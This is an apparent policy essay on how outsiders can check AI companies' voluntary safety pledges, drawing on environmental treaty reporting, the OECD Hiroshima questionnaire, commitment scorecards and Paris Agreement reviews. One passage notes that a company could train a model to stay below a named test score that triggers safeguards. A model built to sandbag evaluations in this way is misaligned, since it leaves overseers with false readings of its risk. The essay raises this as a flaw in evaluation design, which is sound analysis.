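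The trigger in his example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This hypothetical person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A company with such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice. It must also store the model where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it. If the company cannot do both, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

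This form is attractive because people can agree on it while disagreeing about when, or whether, such a model will arrive. Those who think it is far off expect the commitment to require little of them beyond some tests.

A checkable objective has to be clear about both the capability level that triggers it and the safeguard it requires. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework described capability levels and a range of safeguards, but the company would match them case by case, so reaching a level did not commit it to any particular safeguard. Anthropic did name a safeguard, "ASL-3 security", but its own staff then disagreed about whether it had to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights.

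Measuring the trigger is harder still. A conclusive experiment would give some novices the model, withhold it from others and count how many in each group built and released a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes, which are slow and expensive, or written questions, which are quick. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them would probably be little help to a novice, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky's primer therefore describes a buffer, with safeguards starting when tests suggest that the capability is near. He doubted that anyone could ever completely rule a capability out.

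Anthropic has now spent more than a year unable to show that the risk from its models is either low or high. In May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests but that it still could not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company described its capability levels as "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

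Anthropic could act on suspicion in that case because it was able to put the safeguards in place. The next level would have required protection against attackers backed by governments, which Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something almost as drastic. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company with this incentive could give a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. He led the rewrite that removed these triggers, so he had reason to stress their faults, but few employees would invent a pressure that reflects badly on their employer.

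A company that would bear only part of the harm from its model has less reason than the public to use a safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs 1 unit, that a dangerous model without it would cause 50 units of harm, and that the tests leave a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. The expected harm is 5 units, so the public would want the safeguard. If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, its expected loss is 0.5 units, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it would prefer to go without. The public would want the safeguard if the chance of danger is above 2 per cent, and the company only if it is above 20 per cent. Between those figures, they would disagree about the safeguard given the same evidence, and under most safety frameworks the company decides.

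One remedy is to have a score on a named test trigger the safeguard, so that nobody has to judge whether the model has the underlying capability. This makes the promise checkable, but a company could train its model to stay below the score, and a model with a low score might still be dangerous. Another remedy is to apply the safeguard unless an outside body accepts that the capability is absent. Where tests are as inconclusive as those in biology, nearly every advanced model would then need the safeguard, so companies would probably agree to this only if the safeguard is affordable.

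In February 2026, Anthropic moved part of its framework into public goals. It grades its own progress on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. Some are easy to check, such as publishing a set of policy proposals. Another is to develop a red-teaming method that "surpasses the collective contributions" of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program. This goal is harder to check because Anthropic has not said how it would compare the new method with that baseline.

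### What ambitious goals achieve on their own

Past environmental agreements give little reason to expect much from a goal that nobody enforces. Benveniste and colleagues collected 696 international environmental agreements on 73 issues and looked for "aspirational goals", which they define as specific goals that go well beyond existing policy and come with no legal obligation or immediate enforcement procedure. They found specific and ambitious goals in 204 agreements, but 111 of these also set binding targets for the same end. The other 93 belonged to 18 regimes, or groups of related agreements. Excluding small, local regimes left eight, which covered climate change before the Paris Agreement, the ozone layer, acid rain, pollution from ships, sea fisheries, haze in South-East Asia, desertification and plant pests.

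In five of the eight, they found no evidence that governments made costly policy changes after adopting the goal. Governments did change their policies on oil pollution, but American threats to act alone and the industry's discovery of a cheaper way to reduce discharges explain this better than the goal does. Only the acid rain and ozone goals could have influenced policy.

Even in these two cases the evidence is weak. Britain signed the acid rain convention in 1979, resisted deep cuts in sulphur for years and began to soften in 1986. By then North Sea gas, clearer science and rising support for environmental parties favoured a change. On ozone, Britain was still leading the opposition to a European phase-out target for CFCs in December 1987, yet in March 1989 it hosted a conference where countries agreed that a ban should be the ultimate aim. The Montreal Protocol had already named elimination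 as its ultimate objective, so campaigners could cite it. But scientists had meanwhile reported that the ozone layer was thinning much faster than they had predicted. The study concludes that the goals at most strengthened coalitions that already existed.

These findings are much weaker evidence about promises that somebody monitors. The definition excludes goals tied to enforcement procedures because researchers could not tell whether the wording or the procedures had led governments to change their policies. That is a sensible way to study wording alone, but the study therefore did not test whether a non-binding goal works better when parties also have to report on it and answer outside examiners.

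Several of the goals would also fail the seven-part test. The desertification treaty's goal is to "combat desertification", with no date, measure or baseline, so nobody could tell when a government had fallen short. The study counts only goals that are plainly out of reach in the short term, which excludes promises as modest as hiring an auditor by 31 March.

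## Periodic reports and what can be scored from them

If a company promises to hire an outside auditor by 31 March and then says nothing more, outsiders can't tell whether it met the deadline. Regular reports can show whether it did, but only if the company can't choose when to report, which questions to answer or how to count what it reports.

### What a reporting duty has to fix

A reporting duty needs fixed due dates, because a company that has promised to report "as appropriate" can never be late.

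The duty should also fix the period each report covers. If a company reports every May but chooses its own period, one report might cover January to October and the next the following calendar year. Neither report would have to mention a theft of the company's model weights in the November between them.

Asking every company the same questions stops them from writing only about what they did well, but the questions also need common definitions. Suppose two companies report their "serious security incidents". One counts every unauthorised attempt to open a file of model weights and reports 40. The other counts only successful thefts and reports none. Readers could not tell from these figures which company was safer. Reports also need to include totals, because a company that reports testing 12 models may have released 12 or 30.

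A good reporting form makes a company choose an answer before explaining it: done, partly done, not done, not applicable, or withheld for security reasons. A blank counts as "not done". If the form only says "describe your work with outside auditors", a company without an auditor can fill a page with its meetings with auditing firms. The "withheld" option lets a company keep a safeguard secret without reporting that it has none, but companies would overuse it unless an outsider could ask to see the evidence.

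A named senior official should sign the report. That person then has a strong reason to check the answers, and outsiders know whom to question. Where the law punishes false statements, the signature also makes it easier to establish who is responsible.

An entry for the auditor promise might look like this.

| Item on the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Due date of report | 1 May |
| Period covered | The 12 months to 31 March |
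| Question | Did the company sign a contract by 31 March for an outside audit of whether it follows its safety framework? |
| Definition | An auditor is "outside" if the company does not own it or provide more than 10 per cent of its income |
| Answer | Not done |
| Explanation | The company chose an auditor in February but they have not agreed on access to unreleased models |
| New expected date | 15 June |
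| Signed by | The chief risk officer, by name |

This company has missed its auditor promise but kept its promise to report.

### Reporting under environmental treaties

Governments have had such duties for decades and have often neglected them. Raustiala (2001), in *Reporting and Review Institutions in 10 Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a study for the UN Environment Programme, compared major agreements on subjects from wetlands to the ozone layer, using their legal texts, scholarly accounts and interviews with each secretariat. Nine of the ten formally required countries to report on what they were doing. Under the other, the Law of the Sea convention, the secretariat had started an informal process. In most of the agreements few countries reported, often less than half.

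Raustiala thought that most governments reported in good faith but that many, particularly in developing countries, found the work difficult. He recommended offering training and practical help, and making the reports useful to the countries that write them. Difficulty would be a weaker excuse for a late report from Google or Microsoft.

Reporting is presumably one of the easiest duties in a treaty, and because reports are due regularly, anyone can count how often countries submit them. Raustiala wrote that poor reporting suggests, but doesn't prove, that countries also neglect their more demanding duties. Outsiders could apply the same simple test to AI companies long before they could judge whether a company had kept a model's risks below a threshold.

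Missing reports also distort the overall results. If 40 of 100 countries report, and those with the worst records are the least likely to report, the average of the 40 will make the whole group look better than it is.

Specific questions make such gaps easier to see. The Montreal Protocol asked members for their annual CFC consumption. If it had asked for a general account of progress, nobody could have calculated how many had reported fully. Raustiala found that procedures for reviewing performance were most developed where commitments were most specific, with the ozone and endangered-species agreements well ahead of the others. Specific wording may not be the cause, because governments that want scrutiny may also write more specific commitments.

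Fewer than half of the ten agreements had a procedure for reviewing how countries were carrying them out. Under the rest, the secretariat generally collected and circulated the reports with little or no analysis, so governments had little reason to submit them promptly.

Even when its report is accurate, a party can get credit for meeting a target without having changed its behavior. Many members of the whaling convention obey its ban on whaling because they have never hunted whales. A good form therefore requires parties to report what they have changed since their last report as well as whether they met the target.

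### The Hiroshima Process questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 countries issued a voluntary code of conduct through their Hiroshima Process, with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. They later asked the OECD, an intergovernmental policy body, to find a way to monitor whether organisations were adopting the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the result, a common questionnaire built around the 11 actions.

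The OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists its seven areas as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and the advancement of human and global interests. The OECD asked for the first answers by 15 April and published 19 reports that month, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It had 25 reports by the time it analysed the first round. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

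The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full under its name, so readers can compare how two companies answered the same question. But it does not certify or endorse the organisations it lists, and taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework. A published answer is therefore only the company's own account, whereas under the Paris Agreement outside experts also review what governments report.

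The analysis of the first round has the same limit. Zawya reports the OECD's finding that leading developers are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. That finding is based on what 25 organisations wrote about themselves. Participation was voluntary, so organisations with little to report could opt out.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, which is simpler for small businesses and has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or deploy AI. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). They included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and Google reported in the first round and may report again without having pledged.

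The list also includes RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and a preparatory school. Wide membership may spread good habits, but the number of reports is little help in judging the handful of companies that train the most capable models.

The questionnaire's main weakness as a periodic report is that it has no required due date. The OECD accepts reports at any time and only invites organisations to update them each year, so a company that last reported in April 2025 is not late. The nearest thing to a deadline in 2026 was 1 September, when the OECD stopped accepting reports for its next analysis. A company that missed it was only left out of that analysis. Anyone can still compare the list of pledges with the reports the OECD has published to see who has pledged but not yet reported.

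### Reports tied to a model's release

AI companies publish much of their safety information when they release a model, in documents called model cards, system cards or technical reports. These can be far more detailed than answers to a questionnaire about the whole company, because they give test results for a named model. But each company chooses its own format and decides what counts as a release.

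The release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed why that choice matters. Google let the public use the model in March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. Before the card appeared, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

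The promises were too vague to settle whether Google's report was late. The White House promise to report on new models set no deadline and left unclear whether it covered experimental releases, and the Seoul commitments set a date only for safety frameworks. Critics reasonably argued that a safety report is most useful before people start using a model, but Google had never promised to publish one by then. If it had promised to publish "no later than the first day on which the public can use the model, under any label", the report would clearly have been late.

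The content of these documents varies as much as their timing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what 16 companies had published about their main models by the end of 2024. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps to sell them. Only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Amazon and Google described their adversarial testing but not its results. Microsoft published safety tests of its Phi-4 model, but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

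Anthropic's 2026 safety framework added risk reports, published every few months, that explain how its models' capabilities, the threats they pose and its safeguards fit together. Anthropic cannot postpone these reports by calling a release experimental. But it designed the format itself, so readers can compare its risk reports with each other more easily than with anything from OpenAI or Google.

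### Scoring 16 companies on eight promises

The eight White House commitments did not create a common report, so Wang and colleagues had to assemble the equivalent from public documents. They divided the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the clause on societal risks into four: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

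The researchers then collected blog posts, technical reports, model cards, policies and other documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, which made 480 decisions, and gave a source and a quotation for every score. A company received 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise. When the two scorers disagreed, the whole team discussed and settled the score.

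OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had joined the commitments only in July 2024, came last with 13 per cent. The results sections of the full version and of the conference version by Wang and colleagues both give an average of 53.3 per cent, but the abstracts give 52 and 54 per cent respectively. The table uses the results in the full version.

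| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23%, or 17% in the abstract |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

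The two figures for protecting model weights come from two ways of scoring Palantir, a data analysis company. The researchers did not believe that Palantir developed frontier models, so in the detailed scores they passed it by default on all three indicators, which makes the average 23 per cent. If Palantir gets zero instead, the average is 17 per cent and 11 companies have no points. Leaving Palantir out would be more sensible than either and would give about 18 per cent.

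The 92 per cent average for marking AI-generated content has a similar explanation. Eight companies passed because their main models did not produce audio or images. The other eight averaged about 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment. Without the indicators that the first eight companies and Palantir passed by default, the overall average falls to 221 passes out of 445 decisions, just below 50 per cent.

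The average also gives more weight to commitments with more indicators. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for reporting flaws has two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. Weighting the eight commitments equally would lower the overall average from 53 to 49 per cent.

None of these choices changes the general picture. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the scores provide little evidence of whether signing changed what any company did.

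The promises were vague, which made individual scores less reliable. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 per cent, which the researchers call substantial agreement. But two people who each passed 53 per cent of the indicators at random would agree about half the time, so the scorers were only about halfway between chance and complete agreement.

Some of the final scores also look inconsistent. Google passed the indicator on reporting a model's limitations with a short section at the end of a technical report, and the Canadian company Cohere passed by listing the languages its model supported. OpenAI failed because its document on the o1 model discussed several safety problems but did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively. OpenAI also failed the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams. It had a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers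 found no relevant mention of a "trust and safety" team. Wang and colleagues published the reason for every score, so readers who disagree can recalculate the totals.

### Why silence scores zero

One of the indicators for protecting model weights is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who tries to steal a model. In the White House text, companies promised a "robust" programme consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. The table gives some of the scores and the reasons for them.

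| Company | What the researchers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme | 1 |
| Meta | It had stated that it intended to set up insider threat detection | 0 |
| Nvidia | It sold related services to customers but did not clearly disclose using them itself | 0 |
| OpenAI | No evidence | 0 |
| Palantir | Passed by default as a company that did not develop frontier models | 1 |

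OpenAI's zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of such a programme, though it may have had one. Counting silence as failure makes sense because it gives companies a reason to publish. If scorers ignored indicators with no public evidence, a company that published evidence on only three of the 30 and passed all three would get 100 per cent, and publishing anything about a fourth could lower its score but not raise it.

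But this makes the score measure disclosure more than conduct. A company gets 1 for mentioning even a feeble programme in a policy, and 0 if it keeps an excellent programme secret. Anthropic's point shows only that it had told the public about a programme, which may or may not have been "robust". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, that only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything, and that some secrecy about security is legitimate.

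They reply that at least one company met every security indicator, so others could probably disclose more without harm. This is a persuasive argument for disclosing whether a programme exists, since a thief would learn little from that. It is much less persuasive for disclosing how the programme works, which outsiders would need to know to judge its quality. An assessor with access inside the company would be more useful for judging quality than fuller disclosure on the company's website.

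The method can also be too generous. The researchers used only what companies had deliberately published about themselves and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They gave credit for helpful steps even when a company was also doing something that undermined those steps. Meta, for example, passed the indicator on protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

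A score with three values would avoid part of the problem by separating promises that a company has shown it kept, promises that evidence suggests it broke, and promises that outsiders can't judge either way. Most companies would fall in the last group on the insider threat indicator. Readers would still see that these companies had disclosed nothing, but could not mistake this for proof that they had no programme.

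Another remedy is to ask companies what they have done. According to Wang and colleagues, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories a year after they made the commitments, and all but Inflection described their actions. Such replies fill gaps in public documents, but someone still has to check them. Meta, for instance, said it had kept its promise to share information because it had published material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because they read the promise as requiring companies to share information beyond what they made public.

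Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require a report on each promise, perhaps six months after companies make it. They praise an Anthropic web page that lists the company's voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. If all 16 companies had to publish such a page in a common format, researchers could spend more of their time testing evidence instead of searching for it.

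### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety think tank, grades AI companies twice a year. For its July 2026 index, seven researchers and governance experts used public information and companies' survey answers to assess nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ and that no company received an A in any area.

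These grades reflect whether the institute's reviewers thought companies' safety efforts were good enough, and the reviewers called the industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate". Wang and colleagues' percentages for the White House promises measure whether companies had shown that they did what they promised. A company that made modest promises and showed that it had kept them could therefore get a high percentage and still receive a poor grade from the institute.

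The index is more useful for showing how promises change over time. The reviewers found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). They also criticised several companies for gradually reversing bans on military uses of their technology. A scorecard that checks each company only against its current policies would miss such changes, and a company might even score higher after replacing a hard promise with an easy one.

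Mistral, which came last, objected that the index did not suit its approach. The company publishes models that anyone can download and modify, while many of its competitors keep control of theirs. The objection is fair for some indicators, since a company has little reason to guard weights it intends to give away. It is weaker for questions about testing, because Mistral can test a model before releasing it and cannot recall it afterwards.

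Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey, despite what the institute's president, Max Tegmark, described as many requests. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer it either, and all four companies finished among the bottom five. Their safety practices may well be worse than the leaders', but the reviewers also had less information about these companies, and readers cannot tell from the ranking how much each factor contributed to the low placements.

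Scorecards can be useful even when the ranking is open to dispute. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's 2024 study of an earlier index that graded technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. This is evidence that scores help people put pressure on companies, but not that companies improve their practices in response.

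## Review by governments and international bodies

The scorecards that rate AI companies rely on what the companies choose to publish. Governments can ask more of one another, because several treaties require countries to report to an international body and answer questions about their reports. The closest parallel to the AI pledges is the Paris Agreement on climate change, which uses pledge and review: each party sets its own target and others examine its progress.

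### Binding procedures and self-set targets

The agreement legally requires each country to set an emissions target and to report on its progress every two years, but it does not legally require the country to reach the target. The UK government describes its reports as technical, factual documents that it must submit as part of its treaty commitments.

The same split could work for AI companies. A law could require a company to report every 1 May whether it had hired the auditor it promised, without requiring it to hire one.

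### One country's report

The UK's target is to cut its emissions by at least 68 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, with a 1995 baseline for some industrial gases. It filed its first report under the Paris rules on 24 December 2024, a week before the deadline. It submitted its tables on aid to developing countries on 26 February 2025, almost two months late, and the reviewers noted the delay.

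Those reviewers were nine experts from a roster kept by the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention. They came from countries including Brazil, China, Côte d'Ivoire and Japan, and they questioned British officials from 19 to 23 May 2025, mostly in person in London. The government commented on a draft before the UNFCCC published the experts' findings that October as *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2025). The experts found that emissions in 2022 were 50.1 per cent below the baseline and had to fall by another 146 million tonnes to reach the target. They did not say whether the UK was on course, because they thought it was too early in the 2021–2030 period to have enough data.

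Most of the experts' criticism was about measurement. The UNFCCC addendum listing their recommendations records that some of the UK's figures for the carbon content of fuels came from sources dated 1989, 1995 or 2004. Officials replied that the figures were still representative or that they had found nothing better, and the experts asked them to justify this in the next report. The experts also questioned the UK's figure for carbon dioxide from soda ash, an industrial chemical, which was 0.4151 tonnes per tonne instead of the standard 0.41492. Rounding caused the difference of about 0.04 per cent.

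Such corrections are useful because nobody can judge progress towards an emissions target without reliable figures. Outsiders would struggle to find many of these errors unless officials explained the calculations.

Other governments could then submit written questions from 8 March to 8 April 2026, and the UK was expected to try to answer them by 8 May. On 12 June, the UK gave a presentation in Bonn and took questions in a session with eight other countries. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's slides, *UK's Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress*, covered the UK's targets, recent policies and climate aid.

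Thirty-seven countries went through this stage in June. According to UNFCCC's *Procedural summary report on the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress* (2026), they received 182 written questions, all from seven parties, counting the European Union as one. Five of the seven were also being examined. UNFCCC's *Third working group session of the Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* shows that Latvia, Lithuania, Uruguay and Bhutan received no written questions. Delegates asked another 148 questions in the room, but time ran out before the countries could answer 42 of them, so the organisers invited written replies.

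Some questions are minor. In an exchange published by UNFCCC (2025), South Korea asked whether the European Union would replace its report with a keyword-searchable version, and the EU agreed. But the questions and answers are public, so campaigners and journalists can see when a government avoids a harder question.

The process is also slow. When the UK faced questions in Bonn, the latest emissions figure in its report was more than three years old. The UK will not calculate its final result for 2030 until it submits its emissions data in 2032.

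### What the reviewers may not judge

The UK's report included official projections of its emissions in 2030. The table compares them with the target.

| | Emissions, million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 817 | |
| Actual, 2022 | 408 | 50% |
| Projected for 2030, policies adopted by June 2024 | 335 | 59% |
| Projected for 2030, with additional policies | 328 | 60% |
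| Target for 2030 | 261 | 68% |

On these projections, the UK would miss its target by 67 to 74 million tonnes. The experts reprinted the projections but noted that they had not used them to consider the UK's progress. The Paris rules forbid using projections this way unless a country has chosen one as its baseline, so the experts could not point out the gap. Later policies may close some of it.

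The expert reviewers are also not allowed to judge whether a 68 per cent cut is ambitious enough, or whether a government's policies are adequate. EnviroNews Nigeria reports that their reviews are meant to be "facilitative, non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty". A worldwide review every five years considers whether all the targets together are sufficient, but it cannot assess any single country's contribution. A separate committee deals with countries that fail to file.

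Private groups can make criticisms that the official reviewers cannot. Climate Action Tracker's *United Kingdom* (2025) rates the country's overall effort "Insufficient", although it considers the UK's newer target for 2035 compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. This division of labour works fairly well when the official process publishes detailed figures, but it would work badly if applied to AI companies whose official reviewers could not criticise them and whose evidence stayed secret.

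### How many countries have filed

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. The table shows how many parties had filed by various dates and their share of all parties, which the February 2025 count implies number 195.

| Date | First reports filed | Share of parties |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | About 90 | 46% |
| 27 February 2025 | 105 | 54% |
| February 2026 | 129 | 66% |
| November 2026 | 140 | 72% |

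The earliest figure, from Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*, is the least certain. The next two come from Pingault and Martius's *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (2025) and Jigme's *Transparency Outlook* (2026). The latest is in the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for the Antalya climate summit. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments there failed to agree on an overall political text. They therefore never formally endorsed the count.

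The sources count reports differently. UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) covers 101 reports filed by April 2025, fewer than Pingault and Martius had counted in February. The countries that filed those 101 reports produced about three-quarters of the world's emissions in 2020, so the missing countries were mostly small emitters.

Many of the parties that had not filed by February 2025 were not late, because the least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion, according to the UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*. All the parties that had not filed came from the group made up mainly of developing countries. The industrialised countries, which are the better comparison for companies as rich as Google and Microsoft, had all filed.

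A filing rate of 72 per cent is well above what Raustiala found in most older environmental agreements, though it took almost two years to reach. Reviewing the reports takes longer still. By November 2026, experts had completed 112 reviews and 80 parties had reached the stage where other governments question them. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so some countries will have to file again before anyone has questioned them about the first.

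### The IMF and the WTO

Two older systems give reviewers more freedom to criticise. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, normally consults each member every year about its economy. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reviews its members' trade policies every few years.

| | Paris Agreement | IMF consultations | WTO trade policy reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
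| Access | Experts start from the country's report and question its officials | Staff visit and gather their own information from officials and others | The country and the WTO secretariat each write a report, and staff may visit |
| Publication | The country's report, the expert review, and the questions and answers | Only if the country agrees | The reports, and minutes of the discussion |
| Power to criticise | Experts may criticise the reporting but not the target | Staff and the executive board may criticise the country's policies | Other members may criticise its policies but cannot issue a binding ruling |

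The IMF has the best access because its staff do not depend on a government's report about itself. But a government can block publication of a critical report, so outsiders may never learn what the staff found. That veto probably makes officials more willing to talk openly.

WTO members can compare a government's own account with the secretariat's report. The UK's contribution to its 2025 review, in the WTO's *Trade Policy Review* (2025), was under a press embargo until the end of the first session. Members could therefore read it before the public, but the government could not keep it secret indefinitely. An AI review could use a similar delay to give a company time to fix a security weakness before rivals or criminals read about it.

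### What comparisons of review systems show

In *Understanding pledge and review*, Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland (2022) looked for lessons for the Paris Agreement in studies of how international bodies review trade, monetary policy, labour standards and human rights. They searched 3,552 papers and kept 78, which covered the IMF, the WTO, two UN human rights systems and the International Labour Organization (ILO).

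A comparison of five international review systems found that reviews work better when the information is accurate, the reviewers have enough staff, and governments report regularly on what they did about earlier recommendations. The IMF has enough staff, but the other four systems are short of resources. In the WTO and one of the human rights systems, tight schedules leave little time to examine each government in depth. Recommendations are often too vague for governments to act on, just as vague promises are hard to check.

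Expert reviewers produce technical information that governments can learn from, but they exert little political pressure. Review by other governments exerts more pressure, but it also makes the discussion more political and less useful for learning. The Paris Agreement and the ILO use both kinds of review, but the ILO studies do not establish whether the combination works better than either alone.

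Campaign groups and other outside organisations can give reviewers facts that a government leaves out, and can use the review's findings to put pressure on that government at home. But some governments regard the UN human rights committees as less legitimate because the committees rely so heavily on critical groups for information. A body that reviewed AI companies would face the same complaint if it took most of its evidence from campaigners.

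Raiser and colleagues conclude that reviews alone give governments little incentive to make major policy changes. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which review affected how much people pledged but often did not raise their contributions by a similar amount. Their conclusion is plausible but rests on mixed evidence. They did not weight the 78 documents by the quality of their methods, and they acknowledge that political differences between the review systems make cause and effect hard to identify. For instance, a government that may need an IMF loan has a reason to listen to IMF staff that is unrelated to the review's design.

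### When the reviewed party is a company

Trade secrets are the most obvious difficulty. The UK could show foreign experts how it calculates emissions from soda ash because no competitor would profit from knowing. An AI company asked to prove that it protects its model weights would have to describe its defences, which could help a thief, and its test results may reveal what an unreleased model can do. It would help if officials read the records in confidence, as IMF staff do, but the company should not be able to veto publication as an IMF member can. The officials could publish "kept", "not kept" or "could not determine" for each promise and leave out the technical details.

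AI companies also have few peers to review them. Only seven of about 195 parties sent written questions in the June 2026 climate session. At that rate, fewer than one of the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments would send any. AI companies might ask more questions than governments, since they understand one another's technology and follow it closely. Even so, if a few companies asked nothing, there would be very little peer review.

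AI companies that questioned one another would be competing for the same customers and staff. A company might exaggerate a rival's failings, or understate them in the hope of similar treatment. Discussing unreleased products or launch dates could also cause problems under competition law. Governments compete too, but those receiving Marshall aid had to show one another their figures. Independent experts would probably be better reviewers for AI companies, with rivals limited to suggesting questions.

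The parties to the Paris Agreement meet every year and have a permanent secretariat that sends reminders, organises reviews and publishes the results. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments have no equivalent, so if one of them does nothing, no official has to write to it or raise the matter at a meeting.

### Who follows up the AI pledges

Government institutes already examine some of the models these pledges cover. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models, sometimes before release. Its US counterpart signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Developers give both institutes access by agreement.

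This work could supply valuable evidence about some promises. If an institute found that a model gave substantial help with cyberattacks, the finding would help show whether its developer had kept the risk below a promised threshold. It would not show whether the developer had followed its own procedures, because that requires reviewing the company's conduct as well as testing its model. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access also has a reason to avoid publicly accusing it of breaking a promise.

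The AI summits have been better at securing commitments than at checking them. Their priorities have changed with the host government, from safety at Bletchley Park in 2023 to "action" in Paris in 2025 and "impact" in New Delhi in 2026. At the Seoul summit, companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but the agreement did not assign anyone in Paris to read them.

No public body has a mandate to review the Seoul commitments. Companies agreed to seek input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, when setting risk thresholds. They also agreed to share with these parties some details that they cannot make public, and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks. A government may learn a good deal this way, but it has no duty to examine the company's performance or publish a finding. There is no public record of the Paris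 or New Delhi summit appointing a reviewer.

Other international work provides only part of such a review. The OECD publishes companies' answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire but does not verify them. As part of a wider scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report* counted the companies with safety frameworks, much as the five-yearly climate review considers collective progress.

One proposal is to give the summits a small permanent secretariat. It could keep a public list of promises and due dates, send every signatory the same questions, and publish the replies along with the names of companies that did not answer. None of this would require secret information or the power to punish companies. For the auditor promise, the secretariat would write to the company on 1 April and ask for the contract with the prices removed.

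Checking internal safeguards would take far more people. If each review needed nine experts, as the UK's climate review did, reviewing 20 companies every year would mean filling 180 places each time. Many of the people with the right skills work for the companies under review or hope to. The secretariat would also need the companies' consent to see their records, unless a government compelled them to cooperate. It could start by publishing the list of missing replies, then review records once enough companies had agreed to give its experts access.

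## Auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

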